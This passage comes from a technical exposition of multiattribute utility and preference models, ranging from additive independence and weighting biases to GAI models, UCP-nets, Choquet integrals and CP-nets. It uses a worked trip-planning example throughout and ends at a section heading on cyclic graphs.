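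With only two attributes there are no such groups to test, and independence is too weak to guarantee that adding up separate scores will reproduce the person's preferences. The table below adapts an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot to weekend packages. The numbers rank the packages for one person, with 9 for the best.

| | Full board | Half board | No meals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel A | 9 | 7 | 6 |
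| Hotel B | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Hotel C | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Every row falls from left to right and every column falls from top to bottom, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the other. Now take three of the comparisons:

- B with full board beats A with half board (8 against 7).
- C with half board beats B with no meals (3 against 2).
- A with no meals beats C with full board (6 against 4).

If the scores were additive, the three winners would together have a higher total than the three losers. But each hotel and each meal plan appears once among the winners and once among the losers, so the totals are equal and no additive utility can represent this ranking.

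Double cancellation rules out such cases. It requires that if (b, d) ≽ (a, e) and (c, e) ≽ (b, f), then (c, d) ≽ (a, f), because b and e cancel when we add the two inequalities. For two attributes that satisfy solvability and the Archimedean condition, it is enough to assume the Thomsen condition, a weaker version that replaces ≽ with ∼. The Thomsen condition doesn't rule out the preferences in the table, because the person is never indifferent between two packages.

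The trip has three attributes, but the theorem does not cover it because, with three cities and two means of transport, there is usually no value that makes two plans exactly equal. Finite sets of alternatives need an unlimited series of ever longer cancellation conditions, and no finite part of the series is enough for all such sets. Each stated preference is a linear inequality between unknown scores, so in practice linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine whether any scores satisfy them all. If none do, the interviewer can ask the person to reconsider some answers or use the scores that violate the fewest preferences.

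People's judgements are not always additive. In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) asked participants how likely they would be to accept a new COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. Their answers ruled out an additive model with constant weights.

### What changes when results are uncertain

Additive scores that rank sure alternatives correctly may still rank gambles incorrectly. For the standby fare, the traveller's break-even chance of city 3 was 0.8, but treating the totals as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities gives (125 − 80)/(140 − 80) = 0.75. Raising the score of city 1 from 20 to 23 corrects this without changing the order of the twelve plans. Sometimes, though, no additive scores rank the gambles correctly, because an additive utility for gambles requires more than preferential independence.

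The extra requirement is additive independence: only the separate chances of each attribute's values matter, and not how they combine. Consider two gambles on a trip that leaves now:

- a half chance of flying to city 3 and a half chance of driving to city 2;
- a half chance of driving to city 3 and a half chance of flying to city 2.

Both gambles give even chances of each city and each means of transport, and both average 110 under the scores above. A traveller who prefers the second, because it guarantees one good thing, does not have an additive utility.

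Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard treatment of alternatives to the additive form. The two alternatives it presents rely on utility independence, a weaker condition than the additive form requires. A group of attributes is utility independent if preferences between gambles on that group do not depend on the values at which the other attributes are fixed.

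| Form | Condition | Constants for n attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | additive independence | n weights |
| Multiplicative | every group of attributes is utility independent | n weights, which determine one interaction constant k |
| Multilinear | each single attribute is utility independent | one for every group of attributes, 2ⁿ − 1 in all |

For two attributes the multilinear and multiplicative forms coincide. With u₁ and u₂ running from 0 to 1, they are

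u(x₁, x₂) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + k·k₁k₂·u₁(x₁)u₂(x₂), where k₁ + k₂ + k·k₁k₂ = 1.

If k is zero, the utility is additive. If k is positive, the attributes are complements, so a good value on one makes a good value on the other worth more. If k is negative, they are substitutes. Suppose the traveller gives driving to city 2 a utility of 0, flying to city 3 a utility of 1, driving to city 3 a utility of 0.7 and flying to city 2 a utility of 0.5. Then k₁ = 0.7, k₂ = 0.5 and k = (1 − 1.2)/0.35, or about −0.57. The first gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.6, so this form can represent the traveller who wants one good thing for certain.

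Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest a simple test of utility independence. To see whether the length of a holiday is utility independent of its price, the tester offers someone an even chance of two nights or ten and asks which fixed number of nights would be equally good. The tester repeats the question at low, medium and high prices. If the answers agree, apart from small errors, it is reasonable to assume utility independence. The multilinear form allows the most interaction between attributes, but it would need 1,023 constants for ten attributes. Keeney and Raiffa advise using only the additive and multiplicative forms when there are four or more attributes.

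### How the weights go wrong

An attribute's weight measures the value of moving from its worst level to its best, so it depends on the range between them. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job-seeker who calls salary the most important goal but would not take an otherwise worse job for ten Finnish marks more. Bouyssou and Pirlot write that it "makes no sense" to find weights by asking which attribute is more important.

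In the trip example, if city 2 drops out, the city range shrinks from 35 points to 15, and city's share of the total weight should fall from 25 per cent to 12.5 per cent. An interviewer who keeps the old weights would give city 3 the full 35 points and city 1, the worst remaining city, none. Driving to city 3 now would then get 115 points and flying to city 1 now would get 105, which contradicts statement (d).

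People do make this mistake. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found in two experiments that direct ratings of importance did not change with the range at all. Swing weights and weights from trade-off questions, in which people adjust one attribute until two alternatives are equally good, did change, but less than they should have. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment, with a smaller error when they inferred the weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly. Swing questions therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it, and a modeller who changes the list of options should ask for the weights again.

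The list of attributes is wrong if it counts one concern twice. Suppose the list for the trip also includes travel time, which is already the traveller's reason for liking the plane. Giving a short journey another 15 points raises flying to city 2 now to 120, above driving to city 3 now, even though the traveller prefers driving to city 3 now.

The closest experimental evidence on double counting comes from splitting attributes into parts. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole alternatives.

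Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that averages over a large group do not describe individuals, and that averaging tends to even out the weights anyway. The objection is fair, but Pöyhönen's thesis reports a later experiment in which splitting an attribute changed individuals' weights too, though it sometimes lowered the weight of the split attribute.

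One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. If three attributes start with a third of the weight each and we split one in two, its parts together start with half. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, found weights consistent with this among employees of an electric utility and built a model that estimates the bias and corrects for it.

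In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (1997), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 407 people, mostly students, compare three jobs using five weighting methods. With the swing method, 62 per cent used only multiples of ten. Pöyhönen argues that people use numbers mainly to express an order. Someone who gives two attributes 100 and 80 points may give three attributes 100, 80 and 50, so the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest rises from 1.25 to 2 just because the list is longer.

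Methods that use only a ranking of the attributes have this problem built into their formulas. SMARTER, for example, gives the attribute ranked i-th of n the weight (1/i + … + 1/n)/n. With two attributes, the second gets a weight of 0.25. If it is split into two parts that rank second and third, their weights add up to 0.39, even if the person is perfectly consistent.

How much this matters depends on how close the alternatives are. In the 1997 experiment, all five methods put the same job first for 69 per cent of participants. For the other 31 per cent, the recommended job depended on the method, even with only three jobs to choose from. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method and asking more questions than the calculation needs, to reveal contradictions. Pöyhönen also reports that people who learned how the methods work showed less bias, but calls this evidence very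 preliminary because the groups were small.

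## Utility functions in which attributes interact

An additive model gives the plane one score for every date, which is why no scores could fit the traveller's later trips. The remedy is to score timing and transport together, with one number for each combination:

| | Plane | Car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 105 | 80 |
| Later | 0 | 40 |

City keeps its separate scores of 35, 20 and 0 for cities 3, 1 and 2. The totals are now:

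| | Now, plane | Now, car | Later, car | Later, plane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City 3 | 140 | 115 | 75 | 35 |
| City 1 | 125 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| City 2 | 105 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

All five statements hold. The worst "now" plan scores 80 and the best "later" plan scores 75, which satisfies (a). Statement (b) holds because the city scores are the same in every column, and (c) holds because 105 exceeds 80. Statement (d) holds because flying now to city 1 scores 125 and driving now to city 3 scores 115. Statement (e) holds because the worst later drive scores 40 and the best later flight scores 35. The model still ranks the two pairs that the statements left open the same way the additive model did, because the totals for trips that leave now have not changed.

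### The condition behind the model

This is a generalized additive independence model, or GAI model. Its utility function is a sum of scores for groups of attributes Z₁, …, Zₖ, which together cover all the attributes and may overlap:

u(x) = u₁(x restricted to Z₁) + … + uₖ(x restricted to Zₖ).

The model is additive if every group contains a single attribute. With all the attributes in one group, it can represent any utility function but is no more compact than a utility function that isn't split into groups, so the model is useful only when the groups are small.

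Peter Fishburn introduced the model in 1967. Bacchus and Grove's *Graphical models for preference and utility* (1995) gave it its present name and introduced it to AI researchers. A utility function for gambles has this form exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that match in the probability of every combination of values within each group. A utility function of this form implies this indifference because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the expected value of each table depends only on the probabilities of the combinations in that table.

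For the trip, the groups are timing with transport, and city alone. Consider two gambles:

- a half chance of flying now to city 3 and a half chance of driving later to city 2;
- a half chance of flying now to city 2 and a half chance of driving later to city 3.

Both lotteries give the same chances of each city and of each combination of timing and transport, and both have an average utility of 90. To represent a traveller who prefers one of them, the model would need a larger group of attributes that includes the city. But it can represent a preference about how timing and transport combine. For trips to city 2, an equal chance of flying now or driving later has an average utility of 72.5, while an equal chance of driving now or flying later averages 40.

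To find the groups, a modeller can take the attributes two at a time and draw a line between them if, with all the others fixed, the person cares whether good values of the two come together or separately. Bacchus and Grove prove that the resulting graph shows every conditional additive independence in the utility function. If every path from one set of attributes to another passes through a third set, the first two are additively independent once the values of the third are fixed. The modeller then needs only one table for each clique (a set of attributes with a line between every two of them) that is not part of a larger clique.

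The graph can lead to larger tables than necessary. Suppose that u(x, y, z) is the sum of a table for x and y, one for y and z, and one for x and z. The graph is then a triangle, which suggests a single table for all three attributes. With ten values per attribute, that table has 1,000 entries, while the three smaller tables have 300 in total. The general GAI condition captures the smaller model, but Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could reasonably check that condition directly.

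### Finding the best plan one attribute at a time

Suppose the traveller must also choose a hotel with or without parking. Parking matters mostly to someone who drives, so it shares a table with transport:

| | With parking | Without parking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4 | 0 |
| Plane | 0 | 2 |

There are now 24 plans, described by 11 numbers. A program could still add up all 24 totals, but with twenty attributes it needs a method that avoids listing the alternatives. Variable elimination removes one attribute at a time, keeping only the best score that each attribute can contribute:

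1. City shares no table with another attribute. Its best value is city 3, which adds 35 whatever the rest of the plan.
2. Parking shares a table only with transport. The best choice for the plane is no parking, worth 2, and for the car it is parking, worth 4. The program records these choices and replaces the table with a smaller one: plane 2, car 4.
3. Timing also shares a table only with transport. Leaving now is best for both, so the new table reads plane 105, car 80.
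4. Only transport remains. The plane scores 105 + 2 = 107 and the car 80 + 4 = 84, so the plane wins.

Reading back the recorded choices gives the best plan: now, city 3, plane, no parking. Its total is 107 + 35 = 142.

The order in which the program eliminates attributes affects how large the tables become. To eliminate transport first, it would have to merge the two tables that contain transport into one for timing, transport and parking, with eight entries. In general, each step merges all the tables that contain the attribute to be removed. The running time depends mostly on the largest merged table, whose size grows exponentially with the number of attributes in it.

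The amount of computation therefore depends more on how the tables overlap than on how many there are. If twenty yes-or-no attributes form a chain, where each shares a table only with its neighbours, the 19 tables contain 76 numbers, and a program that eliminates attributes in order from one end never needs a table for more than two attributes. If every pair has a table, the tables contain only 760 numbers, but the first elimination involves all twenty attributes, which have 1,048,576 combinations.

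A GAI network helps a program find a good order in which to eliminate attributes. Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, define it as a graph whose nodes are the tables and whose links join tables that share attributes. If two tables share an attribute, some path between them must consist entirely of tables that contain it. When the network is a tree, the program works inwards from the outer tables. An attribute that appears in an outer table but not in its neighbour appears nowhere else, so the program can eliminate it immediately. Merging tables can turn any GAI network into a tree, but it makes the tables larger.

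In *GAI-Networks*, Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz work through an example with seven attributes and 288 alternatives. They describe the utility function with five tables that contain 32 numbers in total, and no step needs a table with more than eight entries. Small tables matter for interactive software because it has to respond quickly. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* puts the typical limit for one interaction with a user at a quarter of a second, even when the program must search a combinatorial set of products.

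### Different tables, same totals

The individual numbers in a GAI model are harder to interpret than those in an additive one. Suppose we subtract 50 from both "car" entries in the table for timing and transport, and add 50 to both "car" entries in the table for transport and parking:

| | Original score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now, plane | 105 | 105 |
| Now, car | 80 | 30 |
| Later, plane | 0 | 0 |
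| Later, car | 40 | −10 |
| Car, with parking | 4 | 54 |
| Car, without parking | 0 | 50 |
| Plane, with parking | 0 | 0 |
| Plane, without parking | 2 | 2 |

Every plan by car loses 50 points in one table and regains them in the other, so all 24 totals stay the same. But the first table, read alone, now appears to show a preference for the plane for later trips, the opposite of statement (e). We can move any function of the shared attributes between two tables in this way. The tables in an additive model share no attributes, so only constants can move between them, and a higher score in a table always means a better value.

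An interviewer therefore cannot simply ask how many points driving later deserves, since 40 and −10 are equally correct. Fishburn's decomposition removes the ambiguity by choosing a default alternative and defining every table entry through the utilities of complete alternatives. Let the default be the plan "later, city 2, plane, with parking", with utility 0. For any plan x, write u(x[S]) for the utility of the plan that agrees with x on the attributes in S and with the default on the rest. Then

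u(x) = u(x[timing, transport]) + u(x[city]) + u(x[transport, parking]) − u(x[transport]).

The last term corrects for counting transport twice. For driving now to city 3 without parking, the formula gives 84 + 35 + 40 − 44 = 115, the same total as before. Here, 84 is the utility of driving now to city 2 and staying at a hotel with parking. With more overlaps, the formula subtracts the terms for intersections of two groups, adds those for intersections of three, and so on.

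Subtracting u(x[transport]) from the parking term gives these tables:

| Timing and transport | Score | Transport and parking | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now, plane | 105 | Plane, without parking | 2 |
| Now, car | 84 | Plane, with parking | 0 |
| Later, car | 44 | Car, with parking | 0 |
| Later, plane | 0 | Car, without parking | −4 |

Every number now has a definition. The −4, for example, is the change in utility when a driver gives up parking.

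Gonzales and Perny obtain such numbers by asking about gambles between complete alternatives that share most attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier object that people cannot handle complete alternatives with more than a few attributes, and show that most questions can be local. For the first table, an interviewer could ask: "Suppose the hotel has parking. Would you rather drive now for certain, or take a gamble in which you fly now with probability p and fly later otherwise?" If the totals are also correct for gambles, the traveller is indifferent at p = 84/105 = 0.8.

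The question must specify the default value for parking, because parking shares a table with transport. It can leave out the city, which shares no table with timing or transport. As long as the city stays the same, it adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the answer.

Answers to local questions, which hold all other attributes at their defaults, place each group's combinations of values on a scale from worst to best. To make these scales comparable, the interviewer still has to ask about complete alternatives, but needs at most two such questions per table. The trip needs only three, one per table, because its default is the worst alternative of all. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their approach with simulated users on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion configurations. They represented the utility function with 378 numbers, using 13 tables of at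 most five attributes each. Gonzales and Perny, however, consider tables with more than three attributes unreasonable to elicit.

A fixed definition does not make the tables easy to read. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example

U(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂),

where no attribute is ever negative. More of any attribute never lowers U. But with zero as the default for every attribute, Fishburn's construction gives the tables 2x₂, x₁(x₃ + 1) and −min(x₁, x₂), and the last of these falls as x₁ and x₂ rise together. So the numbers are well defined, but a person who inspects that table would draw the wrong conclusion about what is good.

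Grabisch and Labreuche prove that the tables can all be chosen to be non-negative and to rise whenever an attribute improves, if each attribute takes finitely many values, no table has more than two attributes, and the ranking of each attribute's values never depends on the others. The result does not apply to the trip, because the traveller's ranking of plane and car depends on the timing.

### UCP-nets

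*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) restricts GAI models so that the best alternative is easy to find and the tables are easier to interpret. A UCP-net is a graph of attributes connected by arrows that form no cycles. The parents of an attribute X are the attributes with arrows into X. Each attribute has a table that scores its values given the values of its parents, and the utility of an alternative is the sum of these scores. The arrows must also form a valid CP-net (see the section below), which means that once the parents' values are fixed, the ranking of X's values doesn't depend on the remaining attributes.

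The trip has arrows from timing to transport and from transport to parking:

| Attribute | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Timing | now 80, later 0 |
| Transport, if now | plane 25, car 0 |
| Transport, if later | car 40, plane 0 |
| Parking, if plane | without 2, with 0 |
| Parking, if car | with 4, without 0 |
| City | city 3: 35, city 1: 20, city 2: 0 |

These scores give the same 24 totals as before. The condition on the numbers is that every attribute must dominate its children. Suppose that x₁ scores at least as high as x₂ for attribute X when its parents have the values p. Then

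f_X(x₁, p) − f_X(x₂, p) ≥ Σᵢ [f_Yᵢ(yᵢ, x₂, …) − f_Yᵢ(yᵢ, x₁, …)]

must hold for all values yᵢ of the children Yᵢ and all values of the children's other parents, which the dots stand for. In words, what we gain in X's own table by choosing its better value must cover whatever we lose in the children's tables.

A simpler test is sufficient but not necessary. For each attribute, the smallest difference between two of its scores under the same parent values must be at least the sum of the largest such difference for each of its children. Timing passes because its smallest difference is 80 and transport's largest is 40, and transport passes because its smallest is 25 and parking's largest is 4.

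When the condition holds, a program can find the best plan by working through the attributes from parents to children and picking the highest-scoring value each time. For the trip, it picks now, then the plane, then no parking, and separately city 3. If the traveller insists on driving, the program fixes the car and picks the rest in the same way, which gives driving now to city 3 with parking, at 119. To compare two plans, the program only has to add up their scores. Both tasks take time proportional to the size of the network. In a general GAI model, comparison is easy but finding the best alternative can be slow, whereas in a CP-net without numbers the best alternative is easy to find but comparisons can be hard.

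If parking were worth 30 to a driver instead of 4, transport would no longer dominate parking, because 25 is less than 30. The program would still pick the plane and score 142, but driving now to city 3 with parking would score 80 + 0 + 30 + 35 = 145. The traveller's preference between plane and car would then depend on parking, while the preference over parking depends on transport. Representing both dependencies would require arrows in both directions, which form a cycle. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging such attributes into one, which is reasonable while the merged attribute has few values. A GAI model can represent the interaction without merging them.

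Picking values in order also fails when values are available individually but not in combination, for example because flights to city 3 have sold out. With elimination, the program can add a table for city and transport that rules out this combination, then continue as usual.

Because attributes near the top of a UCP-net tend to matter most, a program can sometimes choose between two plans before adding up every table. Two plans can differ by at most 40 + 4 + 35 = 79 points in total on transport, parking and city. A plan that leaves now scores 80 points more in the first table than one that leaves later, so its total must be higher. Boutilier and colleagues use the same kind of bound for actions with uncertain results, where each further table may require a lengthy probability calculation.

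### Choquet integrals

Decision analysts often model interaction with a Choquet integral instead. The method first puts all attributes on a common scale. It then assigns a weight v(S) to every set S of attributes, from 0 for the empty set to 1 for the full set, and adding an attribute to a set never lowers the weight. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, s₁ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, and s₀ = 0, the value of an alternative is

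Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) · v(attributes that score at least sᵢ).

The school in the previous section favours physics over languages for students who are weak in mathematics, and languages over physics for those who are strong in it. These weights reproduce its preferences:

| Subjects | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.4 |
| Physics | 0.4 |
| Languages | 0.3 |
| Mathematics and physics | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and languages | 0.9 |
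| Physics and languages | 0.9 |

With 40 in mathematics, a student with 90 in physics and 60 in languages scores 40 + 20 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.4 = 70. A second student, with the physics and languages marks exchanged, scores 67. If both students instead have 80 in mathematics, they score 74 and 81, so the order reverses. Mathematics and physics together weigh little more than either alone, so a student strong in one gains little from being strong in the other.

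The common scale is a demanding assumption. A mark of 60 has to mean the same in physics as in languages, and it is hard to say which city is as good as a plane. The integral also never falls when one attribute's score rises, so with fixed scores for plane and car it cannot represent the traveller's change of preference between now and later. GAI models do not require a common scale or this restriction on how utility changes with each score.

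### Networks built on other kinds of independence

According to Bacchus and Grove, a set of attributes X is utility independent of the remaining attributes Y, in the sense of the previous section, exactly when the utility function can be written as f(Y) + g(Y)h(X), with g positive. Changing Y can therefore rescale or shift the utilities of X but not reverse their order. Engel and Wellman (2008) build the graphs in *CUI Networks* on a conditional version of this property. The resulting products and sums often help less with computation than a plain sum of small tables.

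*Expected Utility Networks* (La Mura and Shoham, 1999) uses ratios of utilities. In its example, someone who is neither healthy nor wealthy has utility 1, wealth alone gives 2 and health alone gives 3. If having both gives 6, wealth doubles utility whether or not the person is healthy, so the two attributes are independent in terms of ratios. If having both gives 4, they are additively independent, because wealth always adds 1. Ratios fit well with probabilities, which also multiply under independence, so a program can break the calculation of expected utility into parts. But the ratios depend on where zero lies. Adding 1 to every number in the first case leaves all preferences between gambles unchanged and gives 2, 3, 4 and 7, so wealth no longer multiplies utility by a constant factor. The modeller therefore has to fix the zero point before using ratios to test for independence.

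In all the models above, the links describe whatever preferences the person has. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes that causal knowledge should determine which attributes may interact. The arrows in Vassend's graphs run from causes to effects. The value of x given y is the difference u(x, y) − u(y), and the total utility is the sum of each variable's value given its direct effects. This is a GAI model whose groups come from the causal graph.

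In Vassend's main example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor also promotes the reaction. Once we know whether the symptoms improved and whether the reaction occurred, the risk factor should not further affect the value of having given the drug. If researchers find that the risk factor does not cause the reaction, it should stop affecting that value altogether. When the causal graph changes, only the tables of variables whose direct effects have changed need revision.

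The argument requires the graph to include every effect that two variables share. Suppose the traveller prefers flying now and driving later because air fares will rise. Timing and transport both affect the price, so price belongs in the model. Two tables, one for timing and price and one for transport and price, replace the joint table for timing and transport. If the traveller simply likes it that way, a modeller can still add "enjoyment of the trip" as a shared effect, but then the graph only restates the preference. The proposal is more useful in fields such as medicine, where researchers can use trials to establish the causal graph without asking anyone what they prefer.

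## Conditional preferences with all else equal: CP-nets

The models in the last two sections need numerical scores, but many people cannot say how many points a flight is worth to them. They can usually say that they would rather fly than drive if they leave now. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, contains only statements of this kind, each ranking the values of a single attribute, all else being equal. Replacing the scores in a UCP-net with rankings gives a CP-net.

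### What "all else equal" means

Logicians studied such statements decades before computer scientists did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) names Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) as the usual starting point. Halldén held that preferring p to q amounts to preferring "p without q" to "q without p". Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) added a principle that holds unrelated matters constant. If r is something that neither p nor q mentions, then p is better than q exactly when p with r is better than q with r, and p without r is better than q without r. Hansson's remark about round and square tables, from the first section, opens *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), a later paper in this tradition that derives preferences between general descriptions, such as "a round table", from preferences between complete alternatives.

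Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman were among those who brought the idea into AI in the early 1990s. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (1994), they show why a program cannot take "p is better than q" to mean that everything with p is at least as good as everything with q. Suppose that someone prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours. On this reading, a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, because of the pay. The badly paid job is also at least as good as the well-paid one, because of the hours. The two jobs must then be equally good, so the person cannot add that they prefer one of them. However many preferences the person states, this reading leaves only three grades: alternatives that satisfy all of them, alternatives that satisfy none, and everything in between. Doyle and Wellman therefore compare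 two alternatives only if they are equivalent in all other respects, and let the context determine what counts as equivalent.

"All else equal" also differs from "all else normal", a distinction Van Benthem, Girard and Roy develop in *Everything else being equal* (2009). In the encyclopedia's example, a man prefers red wine to white, but not if the red wine is poisoned and the white is not. With all else equal, his statement covers a choice between two poisoned wines but not this one, because here the wines differ in more than colour. With all else normal, it covers neither choice. CP-nets use "all else equal", so their statements have to hold in unusual circumstances too. If a circumstance would change the preference, the modeller has to include it as an attribute.

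*Logical conditional preference theories* (Cornelio, Loreggia and Saraswat, 2015) writes preferences as rules about complete alternatives. This form shows most clearly how all-else-equal statements differ from "whatever" statements. "Fish rather than meat, all else equal" ranks (fish, X) above (meat, X) for any dessert X. "Fish rather than meat, whatever the dessert" ranks (fish, X) above (meat, Y) for any desserts X and Y, even if they differ. For the trip, "now rather than later" compares 6 pairs of plans if all else has to be equal, and 36 pairs if it does not.

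### The graph and its tables

Boutilier and colleagues combined such statements with preferential independence to get a compact model. For each attribute X, the modeller asks which other attributes can change the person's ranking of X's values. These are the parents of X. The person then ranks the values of X once for every combination of the parents' values. A CP-net therefore consists of:

- a directed graph with an arrow to each attribute from each of its parents;
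- for every attribute X and every combination u of its parents' values, a strict ranking ≻ᵤ of the values of X.

A ranking ≻ of all the alternatives satisfies the net if, for every attribute X, every u and every combination y of values for the remaining attributes,

u x y ≻ u x′ y whenever x ≻ᵤ x′.

The net implies that A is preferred to B if A stands above B in every ranking that satisfies the net. If A is above B in some of these rankings and below it in others, the two are incomparable. A net is consistent if at least one ranking satisfies it.

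The trip needs a single arrow, from timing to transport, and four rows:

| Attribute | Condition | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | none | now ≻ later |
| City | none | city 3 ≻ city 1 ≻ city 2 |
| Transport | if now | plane ≻ car |
| Transport | if later | car ≻ plane |

The net contains the traveller's statements (b) and (c) exactly. It contains only weaker versions of (a) and (e), because the traveller said "whatever" and the net can express only "all else equal". The net omits statement (d), which changes two attributes at once.

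### Improving flips

An improving flip changes one attribute of an alternative to a value that the net ranks higher in that situation. The trip has 24 of them:

| Attribute | Improving flips | Where they apply | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | later to now | every city and transport | 6 |
| City | 2 to 1, 2 to 3, 1 to 3 | every timing and transport | 12 |
| Transport | car to plane | trips that leave now | 3 |
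| Transport | plane to car | trips that leave later | 3 |

A sequence of improving flips from B to A proves that A is preferred to B, because preference is transitive. This sequence leads from the worst plan to the best:

1. Start with flying later to city 2.
2. Change the plane to the car, which is better for a later trip.
3. Change later to now.
4. Change the car back to the plane, which is better for a trip that leaves now.
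5. Change city 2 to city 3.

Transport changes twice because the new timing reverses its ranking. The traveller could use a shorter sequence here by changing the timing and then the city. In other cases the order of the changes matters. To prove that driving now to city 2 beats flying later to city 2, we have to change to the car first. If we change the timing first, we reach flying now to city 2, and no improving flip leads from there to the car.

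If the graph has no cycle and no sequence of improving flips leads from B to A, then the net does not imply that A is preferred to B. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by noting that any ranking that agrees with every improving flip satisfies the net. If no sequence leads from B to A, at least one such ranking puts B above A.

For trips to the same city, the flips put the four combinations of timing and transport in a single order: now by plane, now by car, later by car, later by plane. The columns of the table below follow that order, and the entries show how many other plans each plan beats.

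| | Now, plane | Now, car | Later, car | Later, plane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City 3 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| City 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| City 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A plan beats another if it is at least as far to the left and at least as high up. The net therefore ranks 48 of the 66 pairs of plans, compared with 64 for the five original statements. It allows 462 strict rankings of the twelve plans, whereas the statements allow three.

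The order of the columns implies a priority that the traveller never stated. Driving now, which violates the preference on transport, ranks above driving later, which violates the preference on timing. In general, violating the preference on a parent is worse than violating the preference on its child, other things being equal. This priority does not settle every comparison. In a dinner example from Boutilier and colleagues, the main course is a parent of the soup, and the soup is a parent of the wine. Meat is preferred to fish. Fish soup goes best with meat, and vegetable soup with fish. White wine goes best with fish soup, and red with vegetable soup. The net does not rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine, which violates the preferences on soup and wine, against fish with vegetable soup and red wine, which violates only the preference on the main course.

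### Finding the best plan

If the graph has no cycle, the best alternative is easy to find with a method called the forward sweep, which visits each attribute only once. It works from parents to children and gives each attribute its best value given the values already chosen. The same method finds the best plan in a UCP-net, but here it uses rankings instead of scores. For the trip, it again picks flying now to city 3.

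If the person has already fixed some values, the sweep keeps them and fills in the rest. A traveller who has to leave later gets the car and city 3. Boutilier and colleagues describe a program of this kind that displays medical records according to a physician's preferences. At first it hides the CT image, so it shows the X-ray with its regions marked, along with a graph of muscle activity. If the viewer zooms in on part of the CT image, the program fixes that choice, repeats the sweep, and now shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes.

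Rules about what to do after someone has broken another rule have the same structure. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a town that forbids dogs and wants no fences, but requires a fence around any house with a dog and wants every fence to be white. The sweep picks no dog and no fence when nothing is fixed, and a white fence when the dog is fixed.

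The sweep picks the best alternative with the fixed values because every other such alternative can be turned into it by improving flips. We go through the other alternative's attributes in the same order as the sweep and change each free attribute to its best value given its parents. The parents already have their final values by then, so every change is an improving flip, and later changes cannot undo it.

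The argument needs a graph without cycles, since otherwise no order puts all parents before their children. It also needs the net to be consistent, and every net without cycles is. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by constructing a ranking. They take an attribute without parents and let it decide first, then do the same with the remaining attributes for each of its values. If timing decides first for the trip, then transport and then city, the result is

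- now by plane to cities 3, 1 and 2;
- now by car to cities 3, 1 and 2;
- later by car to cities 3, 1 and 2;
- later by plane to cities 3, 1 and 2.

This ranking happens to satisfy all five of the traveller's statements. But city has no parents either, so a ranking could instead compare trips by city first. Every trip to city 3 would then rank above every trip to city 1, so flying later to city 3 would rank above flying now to city 1. That ranking also satisfies the net, but it violates (a).

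### What the net leaves open

The two rankings disagree about whether flying now to city 1 is better than driving now to city 3, and whether driving now to city 2 is better than driving later to city 3. The net therefore does not order either pair, although the traveller ordered the first with (d) and the second with (a).

Adding more statements about single attributes would not help. A CP-net directly compares only alternatives that differ on one attribute, so it can rank a pair that differs on two only if some third alternative always comes between them. In the ranking above, driving now to city 2 comes immediately before driving later to city 3. Swapping them changes no comparison between plans that differ on one attribute, so the new ranking also satisfies the net.

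A new single-attribute statement could settle either pair only by putting some other plan between the two, which would contradict the traveller's existing preferences. To rank flying now to city 1 above driving now to city 3, a sequence of improving flips would have to leave city 3 at some point, but (b) makes city 3 the best city in every situation. The opposite ranking needs a sequence that exchanges the plane for the car. For a trip that leaves now, (c) rules that out, and postponing the trip first is not an improvement. The second pair is similar, since one ranking requires leaving city 3 and the other requires moving from now to later.

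These gaps matter when the best plan is unavailable, for example if the flights to city 3 have sold out. Fargier and Mengin describe a CP-net as a set of statements that each change one attribute and hold fixed all the others that are not conditions. Statements that change several attributes at once can express (d), and "whatever" statements, which make one attribute more important than others, can express (a).

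### When the graph has a cycle

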